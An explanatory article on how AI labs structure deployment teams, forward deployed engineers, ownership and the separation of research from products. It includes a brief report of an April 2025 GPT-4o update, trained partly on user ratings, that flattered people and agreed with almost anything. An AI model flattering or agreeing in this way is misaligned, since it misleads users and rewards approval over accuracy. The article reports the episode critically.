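# How AI labs organise deployment units relative to their research and product teams

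## What a deployment unit is and where it sits in an AI lab

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train general-purpose models and sell access to them. A deployment unit is a team or company that puts a lab's models to work inside customers' organisations. Its engineers work alongside the customer's staff, pick a task worth giving to a model, connect the model to the customer's records and software, test the result and stay until people use it. Some units are departments of a lab, and others are separate companies with outside investors. Consulting firms also do much of the same work.

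Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a good example of the work when it announced a new services company in May 2026. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a hypothetical network of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding (turning a visit into the standard codes used for billing), prior authorisations (getting an insurer's approval before treatment) and compliance reviews. A 2024 American Medical Association survey, reported in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches AI healthcare tools amid OpenAI competition*, found that prior authorisations alone take an average of 13 hours of physician and staff time a week.

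Suppose the network buys access to Claude. On the first day it has an API, which lets the network's programs send text to the lab's model and get answers back for a fee. A doctor could paste in some notes and ask for a draft letter to the insurer, and the draft might well be good. But someone would still have to find the notes, look up what that insurer requires for that procedure, check the letter, file it and chase the reply, which is probably most of the job.

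In Anthropic's account, a small team of engineers first sits down with clinicians and IT staff, since the clinicians know where their hours go. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar start for its own deployment company, which briefly assesses where AI would be most valuable and then chooses a few workflows with the customer's managers. Its engineers then design, build, test and launch the system inside the organisation. For the physicians, the first workflow might be prior authorisation for one kind of scan. The engineers connect Claude to the insurers' rules and to the patient records, with access limited to the notes of the patient in question. They settle what the software may send without a human signature, which at first is presumably nothing, and test it on old requests whose outcomes the practice already knows. A couple of clinics then try it, and the engineers fix what they can of the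 problems reported. Eventually they hand the system over to the network's own IT staff.

### Research, product, sales and deployment

The physicians will probably never meet the lab's research team, which trains the models and works out how to improve them. If Claude keeps misreading abbreviations in clinical notes, the researchers can change the next model's training, and every customer benefits.

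The product team turns a model into something many customers can buy in the same form, such as the API, a chat application or a set of ready-made connections. Anthropic's Labs group does the early part of this work. It recruits engineers to build prototypes around new model capabilities, try them on users and drop the ones that fail. The useful product for the physicians is Claude for Healthcare. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* reported that it connects Claude to the US government's database of Medicare coverage rules, the ICD-10 diagnosis and procedure codes and the national registry of healthcare providers. Those connections may save the engineers weeks, but they contain nothing specific to this network, such as which of its clinics still use fax.

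The sales team finds the customer, negotiates the contract and looks after the relationship. A forward deployed engineer works inside the customer's organisation and builds systems on the supplier's technology. OpenAI's job advert *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* separates the two roles fairly clearly by making the engineer responsible for the technical solution from the first conversation to the handover, but not necessarily for the commercial or executive relationship.

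That leaves deployment with the work specific to one customer. In practice the boundary varies. Anthropic's *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026) advertises a job in Applied AI, the company's in-house group of engineers who work with customers. The engineer will test new models before launch, build demonstrations, help colleagues sell, solve hard problems for important customers, and report what they learn to the product and research teams. Anthropic's *Applied AI, Field Research* also includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more on a narrow set of examples and is hard to tell apart from research. In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who heads forward deployed engineering at OpenAI, described his group as a link between the sales side of the company and its product and research teams.

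### Why a general model does not install itself

A model comes with extensive medical knowledge but no access to a particular patient's chart. The chart is in a records system, the claim is in another system, and the insurer's policy is in a document, and each may have its own format and login. Connecting them is ordinary software work, but old software makes it slow. Jarvis gives the example of a customer in Japan with many legacy applications, where moving just one to newer technology can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer on that project might spend one day finding out from the payments team what must not break, the next writing tests based on what they said, and another writing the migration code.

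Permissions are a separate problem, and more of a human one. A billing clerk should not have access to psychiatric notes, so a system acting for the clerk should not either. OpenAI's healthcare engineers have to build in safeguards for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as well as permission controls and audit trails. OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead* lists much the same skills for customers in general: role-based permissions, audit trails, limits on data access and safe rollout. Someone at the customer has to agree to each of these, and may have good reasons to refuse.

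The physicians learn little from a model's score on general medical questions. They need to know how often the system picks the wrong code for their own visits, and what happens when it does. OpenAI therefore asks its healthcare engineers to set acceptance thresholds with each customer, arrange human review and a way to escalate difficult cases, and write down what the system must achieve before launch.

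The last obstacle is that staff have to change their work routines. If software takes over preparing authorisation requests from a nurse, the nurse's job becomes checking them. The nurse needs scheduled time to do this, and someone has to be accountable for mistakes. Otherwise, staff will either ignore the tool or approve everything it produces.

A better model would surely make some of this work unnecessary, since a capable model can write connecting code and draft the tests. But it cannot authorise itself to read patient records, and a sensible customer would not want it to. Jarvis told Ojstersek that the role's value lies in solving the customer's problem rather than in writing code, and that engineers should ideally make themselves obsolete, since they probably haven't solved a problem if the customer needs them again for it.

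The labs also have a commercial reason to care about deployment. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) argues that as the best models become more alike, labs find it harder to win customers on model performance alone, and helping customers use the model matters more. This is a journalist's reading, though it fits how much the labs have invested in deployment.

Some customers don't need a lab's engineers. According to an Anthropic case study, the American health system Banner had given every employee access to BannerWise, its Claude-based tool, by the end of 2025, and its team was also developing an automation agent. Companies' case studies of their own customers tend to be favourable, but Banner evidently has staff who can do this work. Anthropic's stated reason for the new services company is that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems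 mostly lack such staff.

### The four basic arrangements

A deployment unit can be an **in-house team**, whose engineers are the lab's employees and answer to its managers. Anthropic's forward deployed engineers belong to Applied AI, and Anthropic places them with its "most strategic customers". OpenAI has an equivalent group. This arrangement keeps the engineers close to the people who build the models, and the lab pays their salaries.

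Some deployment units are separate companies that the lab controls. The engineers work for the separate company, but the lab holds most of the votes and can set its direction. The main example is the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which launched in May 2026. OpenAI calls it both a standalone business unit and an extension of OpenAI. These descriptions are mostly compatible because DeployCo can hire, set prices and buy other firms at its own pace, while OpenAI keeps the final say.

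**A deployment unit can be a standalone company that the lab co-owns.** An example is Ode with Anthropic, an AI services company that Anthropic founded with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and other investors. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), its core is the staff of Fractional AI, an acquired services firm, and engineers from Anthropic.

**Outside partners.** The lab supplies the model and usually some training and support, while another firm deploys it for its own clients. Many of these partners are systems integrators, firms that connect and install technology from several suppliers for large organisations. Anthropic says that such firms lead this work for the world's largest enterprises, and names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among its partners. In healthcare, Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic bets bigger on healthcare with Optum tie-up, UST integration* reports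 that the technology services company UST is building Claude into CarePath, its platform for insurers and providers. A physician network that used CarePath might therefore get Claude without dealing with Anthropic.

A lab can use several of these at once, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do. The categories also overlap. Ode is a co-owned company and a member of Anthropic's partner network. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey & Company are investors in DeployCo, but firms of their kind might also compete with it. Descriptions of DeployCo's legal form differ too. *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, calls it a joint venture, meaning a company that two or more others set up and own for a shared purpose. OpenAI calls it "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI". Both descriptions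 can be true, because the term "joint venture" doesn't specify which owner is in charge.

### Votes, accounts and who gets paid first

*Majority control* normally means holding more than half the votes. Regulation S-X, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for company accounts (reproduced online by Chan Robles), defines a majority-owned subsidiary as one where the parent and its other majority-owned subsidiaries hold more than 50 percent of the voting shares. Control is a broader term, which Deloitte's *Application of Regulation S-X (17 CFR Part 210)* defines as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means.

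A *minority stake* is half the votes or less, usually much less. Its owner can still have influence through a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. A lab also has a source of influence that most minority owners lack, since the company may depend on the lab's model.

*Consolidation* means adding a subsidiary's accounts to the parent's as though the two were one business. Deloitte's *Appendix D — Voting Interest Entity Model* gives a majority of the votes as the usual condition, with exceptions. Deloitte's *Consolidated and Combined Financial Statements* describes exceptions in both directions. A parent may have to leave out a majority-owned subsidiary that is in bankruptcy, because the parent no longer really controls it, and may have to include a company in which it holds no majority, because it controls that company in substance.

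Whether a lab controls its deployment company affects what the lab reports in its accounts. A hypothetical deployment company earns $100 million in fees and spends $130 million, mostly on engineers, so it loses $30 million. If the lab owns 60 percent and controls the company, the lab's accounts include all $100 million of revenue and all $130 million of costs. The lab then assigns 40 percent of the loss, $12 million, to the other owners, on a line called the noncontrolling interest. If the lab owns 30 percent and has influence but not control, it normally uses the equity method and reports only its $9 million share of the loss, so the engineers' salaries don't appear among the lab's costs.

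Suppose $20 million of that spending goes to the lab for use of its models. Consolidation cancels transactions within a group, according to Achievable, a site for accounting students, so the $20 million drops out of the lab's reported revenue if the lab controls the unit. It generally stays in if the lab holds only a minority stake. A lab that wants to look like a software business, with high revenue and few employees, therefore has some reason to prefer a minority stake, though this doesn't show that any lab has chosen one for that reason.

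A *preferred return* is a return that some investors are owed before other owners share in the profit. Because of it, a lab can hold most of the votes in a deployment company and still receive none of the profit in a year when profit is low. Suppose investors put in $100 million and are owed 10 percent a year first. If the company has $10 million to distribute, they take all of it. If it has $25 million, they take $10 million and the owners divide the remaining $15 million however they have agreed.

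### Four questions about any unit

*Who owns it?* This means the votes, and also the claims on profit, which may belong to different people.

The lab might pay for a deployment unit as a cost of selling its models, the customer might pay fees, or investors might cover losses while the company grows. Each source of funding probably influences the work a little differently. Engineers on the lab's budget have a reason to favour projects that use the model heavily, and engineers paid for by fees have a reason to stay with the customer longer.

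An engineer's employer only partly determines who directs the engineer's daily work. OpenAI tells new forward deployed engineers to expect to spend about half their time on the customer's site, Jarvis said, and in Japan and the United Arab Emirates the figure is about 80 percent. At the physician network, an Ode engineer and an Anthropic engineer might share a desk but report to different bosses, while a clinic manager wants the fax problem fixed quickly.

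Deployment teams can pass what they learn and build back to research and product teams. On the Japanese project, the engineers found that a model kept making simple mistakes. Jarvis says they try to give researchers a specific problem rather than the customer's original complaint. For example, they might report that the model struggles with certain translations from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, a newer one, and needs more training data of that kind. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* includes this feedback in how the company judges the job, along with whether customers use the system and whether it changes their work. Product teams can also benefit, for example from a test suite or a connection that the next hospital can reuse.

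How much a lab learns from its customers may depend on where its deployment engineers work. Jarvis said that OpenAI deliberately keeps its in-house group fairly small, at around 140 people in August 2026, and focused on insights for product and research, while DeployCo grows to serve customers. If that division holds, most contact with customers will happen at DeployCo, whose main job isn't learning from them. Contracts also limit what a lab can do with customer data. Anthropic's terms for schools bar it from training models on customer content, and a physician network would have at least as much reason to ask for the same. Under such terms, an engineer could tell researchers that Claude misreads a certain abbreviation, but would have to make up examples rather than pass on real ones.

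## 2019 to 2025: how labs divided research from products

In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and no product to sell. It had started as a nonprofit in 2015, but its leaders had concluded that larger models would take billions of dollars to train, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) listed three areas of work there: capabilities, safety and policy. The subsidiary had no product team. OpenAI hoped to put off deciding how to earn a return until it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

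Investors in the subsidiary accepted a cap on their returns, set at 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board included Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. These rules limited investors' influence over the final decisions. The company had no sales at that point, so the rules did not separate research from sales.

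### Microsoft as investor and reseller

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. This was probably the cleanest separation of research from products that OpenAI ever planned, since the salespeople would work for a different company. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority", and that it had not used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never took a voting seat, though it had a non-voting observer on the board for some months until July 2024.

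The plan lasted less than a year. In June 2020 OpenAI launched its own API, with GPT-3 as its main model. OpenAI (2020) said it wanted the revenue to pay for research and wanted to see what goes wrong when people use AI systems in practice. Its staff reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. They could also cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for spam or harassment, because API customers never held a copy of the model.

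In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while continuing to sell access to the same model through the API (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft later built OpenAI's models into Bing, Office and Windows and sold access to them through Azure, its cloud service. According to an agency story in the Lokmat Times, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, a few teams at Microsoft had access to the models' code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company that has the weights can run a model on its own computers without going through the lab each time.

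### From the API to ChatGPT

Selling the API helped OpenAI's researchers directly by giving them customers' prompts to use in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how they took these prompts, paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and trained GPT-3 further on the results. The people judging the answers preferred those of a model retrained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method and released it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview.

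Mira Murati was still leading both research and product at OpenAI, along with partnerships, when she became chief technology officer in May 2022. In the same reshuffle, Brockman became president while also training the company's main models (OpenAI, 2022). Brad Lightcap, who had overseen finance, legal, people and operations, became chief operating officer and took on commercial strategy. When Murati left in September 2024, Altman told staff that the heads of research and the heads of the applied team, which built the products, would each report to him.

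### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing the same models and needed a way to agree on when a model was ready, so they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023), answering questions from the British government before its AI Safety Summit, dated the board's procedures to 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that crossed one before its first release or before its use in further products. By 2023, the board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

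The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

Parts of the story had been public for years. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing the Bing chatbot in India since November, and that it already had the problems that later embarrassed the company. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the skipped review. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed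 them beforehand.

That admission confirms that the test happened, but it is less clear who at OpenAI knew about it and when. Windows Central later reported that Altman had attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If OpenAI did advise against the test, someone there must have known about it in advance.

Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, and Bing's managers answered to Microsoft's chief executive. OpenAI had an agreement and a say on a joint board. Its executives could object to the test, but they could not end it by cutting off access, as they could with an API customer. They also had good reason to avoid a fight with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly with the public launch of Bing's chatbot,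 and Microsoft launched it in February 2023 anyway.

The Indian test probably did little harm. But the same thing could happen with any distributor that has its own copy of a model and its own chain of command, because a joint board can only review the tests it knows about.

OpenAI has since built up its own review process. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, with members from several departments, that assesses a model's risks and advises the company's leaders. A board committee formed in May 2024 oversees major releases.

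### The safety staff who left in 2024

In mid-May 2024, Jan Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, where they had led the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In the best-known complaint about OpenAI's priorities, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received its promised share. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

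Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do and would do it. In a longer reply, Brockman and Altman pointed to the work behind earlier releases and said that OpenAI would accept delays if a model took longer to reach its safety standard. They did not address the 20 percent.

Other departures were less hostile. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that in August 2024 two more senior people left and Brockman began a sabbatical. One of the two who left, co-founder John Schulman, moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). He said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to that research and that he was not leaving for lack of support for it.

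Leike also went to Anthropic, so both men were joining a competitor when they gave these opposite accounts. Outsiders could check only his complaint about computing power, and the reporting supports it. His posts are weaker evidence that product launches overrode safety reviews, because he named no launch where this happened.

### A chief executive for applications

OpenAI made the division between research and products official in May 2025. Altman told staff that Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart and an OpenAI director, would become CEO of Applications and report to him (OpenAI, 2025). Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report to Altman directly. Applications would hold all of the company's products and business operations (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*). Lightcap, the finance chief Sarah Friar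 and the product chief Kevin Weil came to report to Simo (Сизов, 2026, *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*).

Altman's stated reason was mostly OpenAI's size. He wrote that OpenAI had become a product company and an infrastructure company as well as a research lab, and that each could be a large company of its own. In practice, if a product manager wanted something changed in the next model and a researcher refused, the first boss they shared was now Altman. This protected researchers somewhat from product managers but not from Altman himself.

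The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025 changed OpenAI's ownership but not these reporting lines. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Removing the cap on returns made it easier to raise money and possible to list on the stock market. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, but the Foundation stayed in control because it appoints OpenAI Group's directors.

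### What became of these posts in 2026

Simo held her post for about a year before going on medical leave in April 2026, by which time her title was CEO of AGI deployment. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman took over the product organisation, while Friar, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the revenue chief Denise Dresser divided up business and operations. Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to work on "special projects", reporting to Altman. These included a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. Planning for what became DeployCo therefore took place outside both the product organisation and the revenue team.

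Brockman's product role became permanent in May. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who ran the coding tool Codex, took charge of the core product, Nick Turley of enterprise and Ashley Alexander of consumer products. Brockman also kept his work on infrastructure, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). That work includes the supply of computing power, which is always short and which both products and research need.

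Then the rest of the 2025 arrangement ended. Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*). Lightcap and Dresser announced their departures in the same week of August. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that Dresser had been filling in for both Lightcap and Simo, and quoted her as saying that the decision to leave was hers. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* later reported that Brockman had called to tell her that her time at the company was ending. OpenAI (2026) named Dali Rajic, previously president of the security company Wiz, as her successor.

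By late August, Brockman ran product and nearly all of the commercial operation, and reported only to Altman, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* of reporting by The Verge. A person familiar with the changes told Axios that Brockman hoped his new team would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic among business customers (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

Safety Systems also stopped reporting directly to Altman. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Safety staff may now find it easier to influence a model while researchers are still training it. But their manager is also responsible for research and may feel some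 pressure to finish the model on time.

### Google puts the app under the lab

Google had the opposite problem. It did plenty of research but was slow to turn it into products. It had owned DeepMind, a London lab, since 2014 and had a second lab, Google Brain, in California, while other divisions ran Search and the rest of its products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA. But it did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT's release.

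In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. The team behind the Gemini chatbot app stayed in another division until October 2024, when Pichai moved it into Google DeepMind. Sissie Hsiao, who led the team, then reported to Hassabis. Pichai said the move would improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app faster. The team behind Google's tools for developers who build on Gemini joined Google DeepMind in early 2025. Google Cloud, which sells to large companies, remained a separate division.

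Hassabis therefore has to make trade-offs between research and products within one organisation, whereas at OpenAI those decisions go up to Altman. If the app needs more chips, Hassabis can take them from a research project, and he has to explain the decision to both teams.

### Anthropic's early products

Anthropic divides product work partly by how finished the product is. Its Labs group builds prototypes, and its main product organisation makes products reliable enough for many customers. Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as its first chief product officer in May 2024. In January 2026 he moved to Labs to work alongside Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, and Ami Vora took over the main product organisation.

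The case for a group like Labs is that nobody knows in advance which new abilities people will pay for, and a team with thousands of paying customers to support can't easily drop a product that disappoints. Anthropic's favourite example is its coding tool, Claude Code, which it says went from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months. Anthropic publishes much less about the prototypes it dropped, so it is hard to judge from one success how often the method works.

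### Does separating them work?

The usual argument for keeping research apart from products is that separation preserves focus, and OpenAI made this argument in 2019. Its experience with the API was better than it had feared, and a year later it wrote that selling a product had sharpened its focus on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT grew out of that work, but other kinds of research suffered. TechBriefly (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had refused or cut funding requests from researchers who worked on anything other than language models, and that the teams behind its image and video generators were short of resources. This happened after the 2025 reorganisation, which had kept Research out of Simo's division. In December 2025 Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. Because he headed both reporting lines, separating them did little to protect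 research from his priorities.

Separating research from products seems to help more with long projects. DeepMind spent years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without having to show that anyone would buy it, and the work won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind could afford this because Google's advertising business funded it. OpenAI had no parent company with that kind of income in 2019, so its researchers needed customers fairly soon.

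The main arguments for joining research and product teams are speed and shared evidence. Google's record since the merger is consistent with the argument about speed. Google released a chatbot later than OpenAI did, but by late 2025 OpenAI was worried about Google's progress. Praise for Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, was one cause of Altman's memo. The reorganisation doesn't fully explain that progress, since Google also had its own chips and a great deal of money.

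Chen told the Financial Times that combining research with deployment improves OpenAI's science by speeding up feedback and adding rigour. The training method behind ChatGPT is good evidence for this, but an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is evidence against it. OpenAI trained the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the tests with users looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days. People often like flattery, so ratings that accurately reflected what users enjoyed were a misleading measure of the model's quality.

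Researchers can also come under pressure to produce evidence that suits the product. TechBriefly describes the farewell message of an OpenAI researcher who saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of the company.

The evidence also has to reach the lab. Prompts from OpenAI's own API customers helped train the models that led to ChatGPT. When businesses bought the same models through Azure, Microsoft's terms kept their prompts and the models' answers from OpenAI, so OpenAI could earn money from these customers for years and learn very little about how they used the models.

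## 2023 to 2025: engineers placed inside customers' companies

A lab can learn how businesses use its models by placing engineers in its customers' offices. OpenAI did this for a few customers from 2023 and set up a dedicated team in 2025. It took the idea and the job title, forward deployed engineer (FDE), from Palantir, an American company that sells data software to intelligence agencies, armed forces and large businesses.

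### Palantir's Deltas

In its early years Palantir needed engineers on site just to keep its software running. By about 2012 the software was stable, but it had little to show customers because their data was still in 20 different places. In a talk on AI Engineer's website (2026), Meurer compared the software to a cinema with no films. Palantir's engineers therefore took on connecting the data. They also had to find out what the records meant, since two systems might use different names for the same thing.

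Palantir originally called these people solutions engineers and integration engineers, which are low-status jobs at most software companies. In 2011 it renamed them forward deployed engineers and nicknamed them Deltas, after the US Army's Delta Force (Hollands, 2026, *Forward-deployed Job Titles*). Until 2016 Palantir had more forward deployed engineers than other software engineers (Orosz, 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*).

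Kevin Bai, who worked at Palantir and is now in Anthropic's Applied AI team, explains in *Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (2026) why Palantir needed so many forward deployed engineers. He compares what a company sells with who buys it. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, is complicated, but its buyers are software engineers who can work it out. Slack's buyers often have no technical training, but Slack is simple. Palantir sold a platform on which customers had to build their own applications, and many customers, such as oil companies, had few people who could build them. Palantir sent engineers along with the software so that customers could buy a result instead of a tool they might never learn to use.

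A lab selling access to a general model has much the same problem.

### FDEs, consultants and sales engineers

These jobs overlap, and companies use the titles loosely. The table gives the usual differences.

| Role | What they build | Who usually pays | Who keeps the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Advice and plans, sometimes a custom system | The customer, by the day or the project | Usually the customer |
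| Sales engineer | Demonstrations before the sale | The supplier, as a cost of selling | The supplier, if anyone needs it again |
| Product engineer | One product for many customers | The supplier | The supplier |
| FDE | A working system for one customer, on the supplier's platform | The customer, the supplier or both | The customer keeps its own system, and the supplier reuses the general parts |

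The contract determines legal ownership. Bai's rule of thumb is that behaviour only one customer needs should stay in that customer's system, while anything useful to others should eventually move into the shared platform. This is probably the biggest difference from consulting. A consultant may reuse experience on the next project, but an FDE's employer can build the work itself into its product.

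In practice, forward deployed engineers (FDEs) help with selling. Orosz found that many startups offer undecided customers an FDE to show that the product can work for them. The job described in OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* includes planning prototypes and full systems alongside the account's salespeople. University of Kentucky's *Forward Deployed Engineer Interview* (2026), a guide for job seekers, instead places FDEs' work after the sale, citing an analysis of 1,000 job postings in which none carried a sales quota.

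Job postings for forward deployed engineers rose more than 1,000 percent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, according to Fore (2026). Some of this increase is certainly relabelling, though Palantir's own forward deployed engineers also began with a change of title. Andrusko (2026), who invests in startups at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and has heard hundreds of founders' pitches, complains in *The Palantirization of everything* that some companies give the title to sales engineers, or to junior staff who have to do three jobs at once.

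### OpenAI's team

In 2023, the bank Morgan Stanley became the first large company to use GPT-4 in its work. Colin Jarvis of OpenAI described the project in a late 2025 interview, which the software company ZenML summarised in *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025). The bank wanted its financial advisers to get answers from its research reports. OpenAI's engineers had a working system in six to eight weeks, although they had to develop much of the search method themselves. They then spent another four months running pilots and measuring and correcting mistakes to earn the advisers' trust. In the end, 98 percent of the advisers used the system, and use of the research reports tripled. These figures come from OpenAI's account of its own project, but the timetable is believable.

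Jarvis had joined OpenAI in November 2022, when it had fewer than 200 people. He also ran projects for the payments company Klarna and for Coca-Cola, according to DLD's *Colin Jarvis*. The Coca-Cola work included tuning the image generator DALL-E 3, before its release, for the company's Christmas campaign.

This work had little support inside OpenAI at first. From its first developer conference in late 2023 through much of 2024, the company concentrated on consumers, and Jarvis and his colleagues felt that nobody was paying attention to their business projects. Interest revived in late 2024, and OpenAI approved a dedicated team. The team started with one or two people in Europe and a first project for the tractor maker John Deere, according to a second summary of the interview by ZenML.

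The team had two engineers at the beginning of 2025 and 39 by the time of the interview, and it aimed to have 52 by the end of the year. By August 2026 it had about 140. According to a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Chinese by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, Arnaud Fournier, now DeployCo's chief technology officer, had led more than 100 FDEs at OpenAI for four years. OpenAI can't have had a team of that size for four years, so the period presumably includes earlier work with customers.

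Jarvis said that customers qualify by the value of their problem, which should be between tens of millions and a few billion dollars, rather than by a minimum contract. OpenAI takes some projects because it has a product in mind and wants a customer to develop it with. It takes others, for example in chip design or the life sciences, because the problem is hard and might teach its researchers something. Usually one to five engineers join a customer, for a few months to several years. OpenAI also planned to lend some of these engineers to DeployCo.

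OpenAI lists some of the team's jobs under "Model Deployment for Business" but publishes no organisation chart showing who Jarvis, the team's head, reports to. That reporting line may matter less than it did in 2025, because by August 2026 Greg Brockman ran both product and nearly all of the commercial side. Research still had a separate head.

### Anthropic's Applied AI team

Garvan Doyle heads forward deployed engineering for the Americas at Anthropic, according to Hellman & Friedman. These engineers belong to Applied AI, and Anthropic now calls them Frontier Deployed Engineers. Anthropic has released much less than OpenAI about the group's size and early projects, and it doesn't publish who the head of Applied AI reports to.

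OpenAI keeps its FDEs separate from its solutions architects, who advise customers on how to use its products, while Anthropic puts several kinds of customer engineer in one group. An Anthropic engineer with a customer problem may therefore have a teammate who is trying out the next model, which should make it easier to check whether that model solves the problem. The drawback is that a group that also supports sales will always have urgent deals to help with.

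### From a failure to a fix

One of OpenAI's largest projects in 2025 was for a European chipmaker. OpenAI's engineers first spent several weeks on site, studying how the company designed its chips, checked them and measured their performance. They found that the chipmaker's engineers who checked the designs spent 70 to 80 percent of their time fixing bugs and maintaining compatibility. Each morning those engineers faced hundreds of failures from overnight tests.

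A general model can read an error message but can't identify which of the chipmaker's logs to check next. So before building much, OpenAI's engineers asked the customer's experts to show them how they tracked down a bug, which typically took about 20 actions. The team turned these actions into evals (tests with known good answers) to measure whether the model looked in the right places. It also adapted a copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to record what the model did at each step.

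Next the engineers worked around the model's limitations. At first it only investigated each failure and wrote a report for a human to act on. Once the chipmaker's staff came to trust the reports, the team let it propose repairs. It could not test these repairs, so the engineers gave it an environment for running the code. By late 2025 the first divisions to use the system were 20 to 30 percent more efficient, and the project's overall target was 50 percent.

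Sometimes the best workaround is to keep the model out of a decision. For a carmaker in the Asia-Pacific region, the team built a system to replan supplies after a disruption such as a new tariff. The carmaker always wanted at least two suppliers for critical parts like tyres. The engineers wrote ordinary code to check every plan for this rule, rather than relying on the model to apply it, and let the model compare the plans by running them through a simulator.

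Someone then has to decide whether researchers should improve the model, the product team should build a permanent feature for everyone, or the workaround should stay with the customer. The rule about tyres belongs with the carmaker. Repeated errors in COBOL translation are a matter for research, though Ojstersek doesn't report what came of Jarvis's request for more training data.

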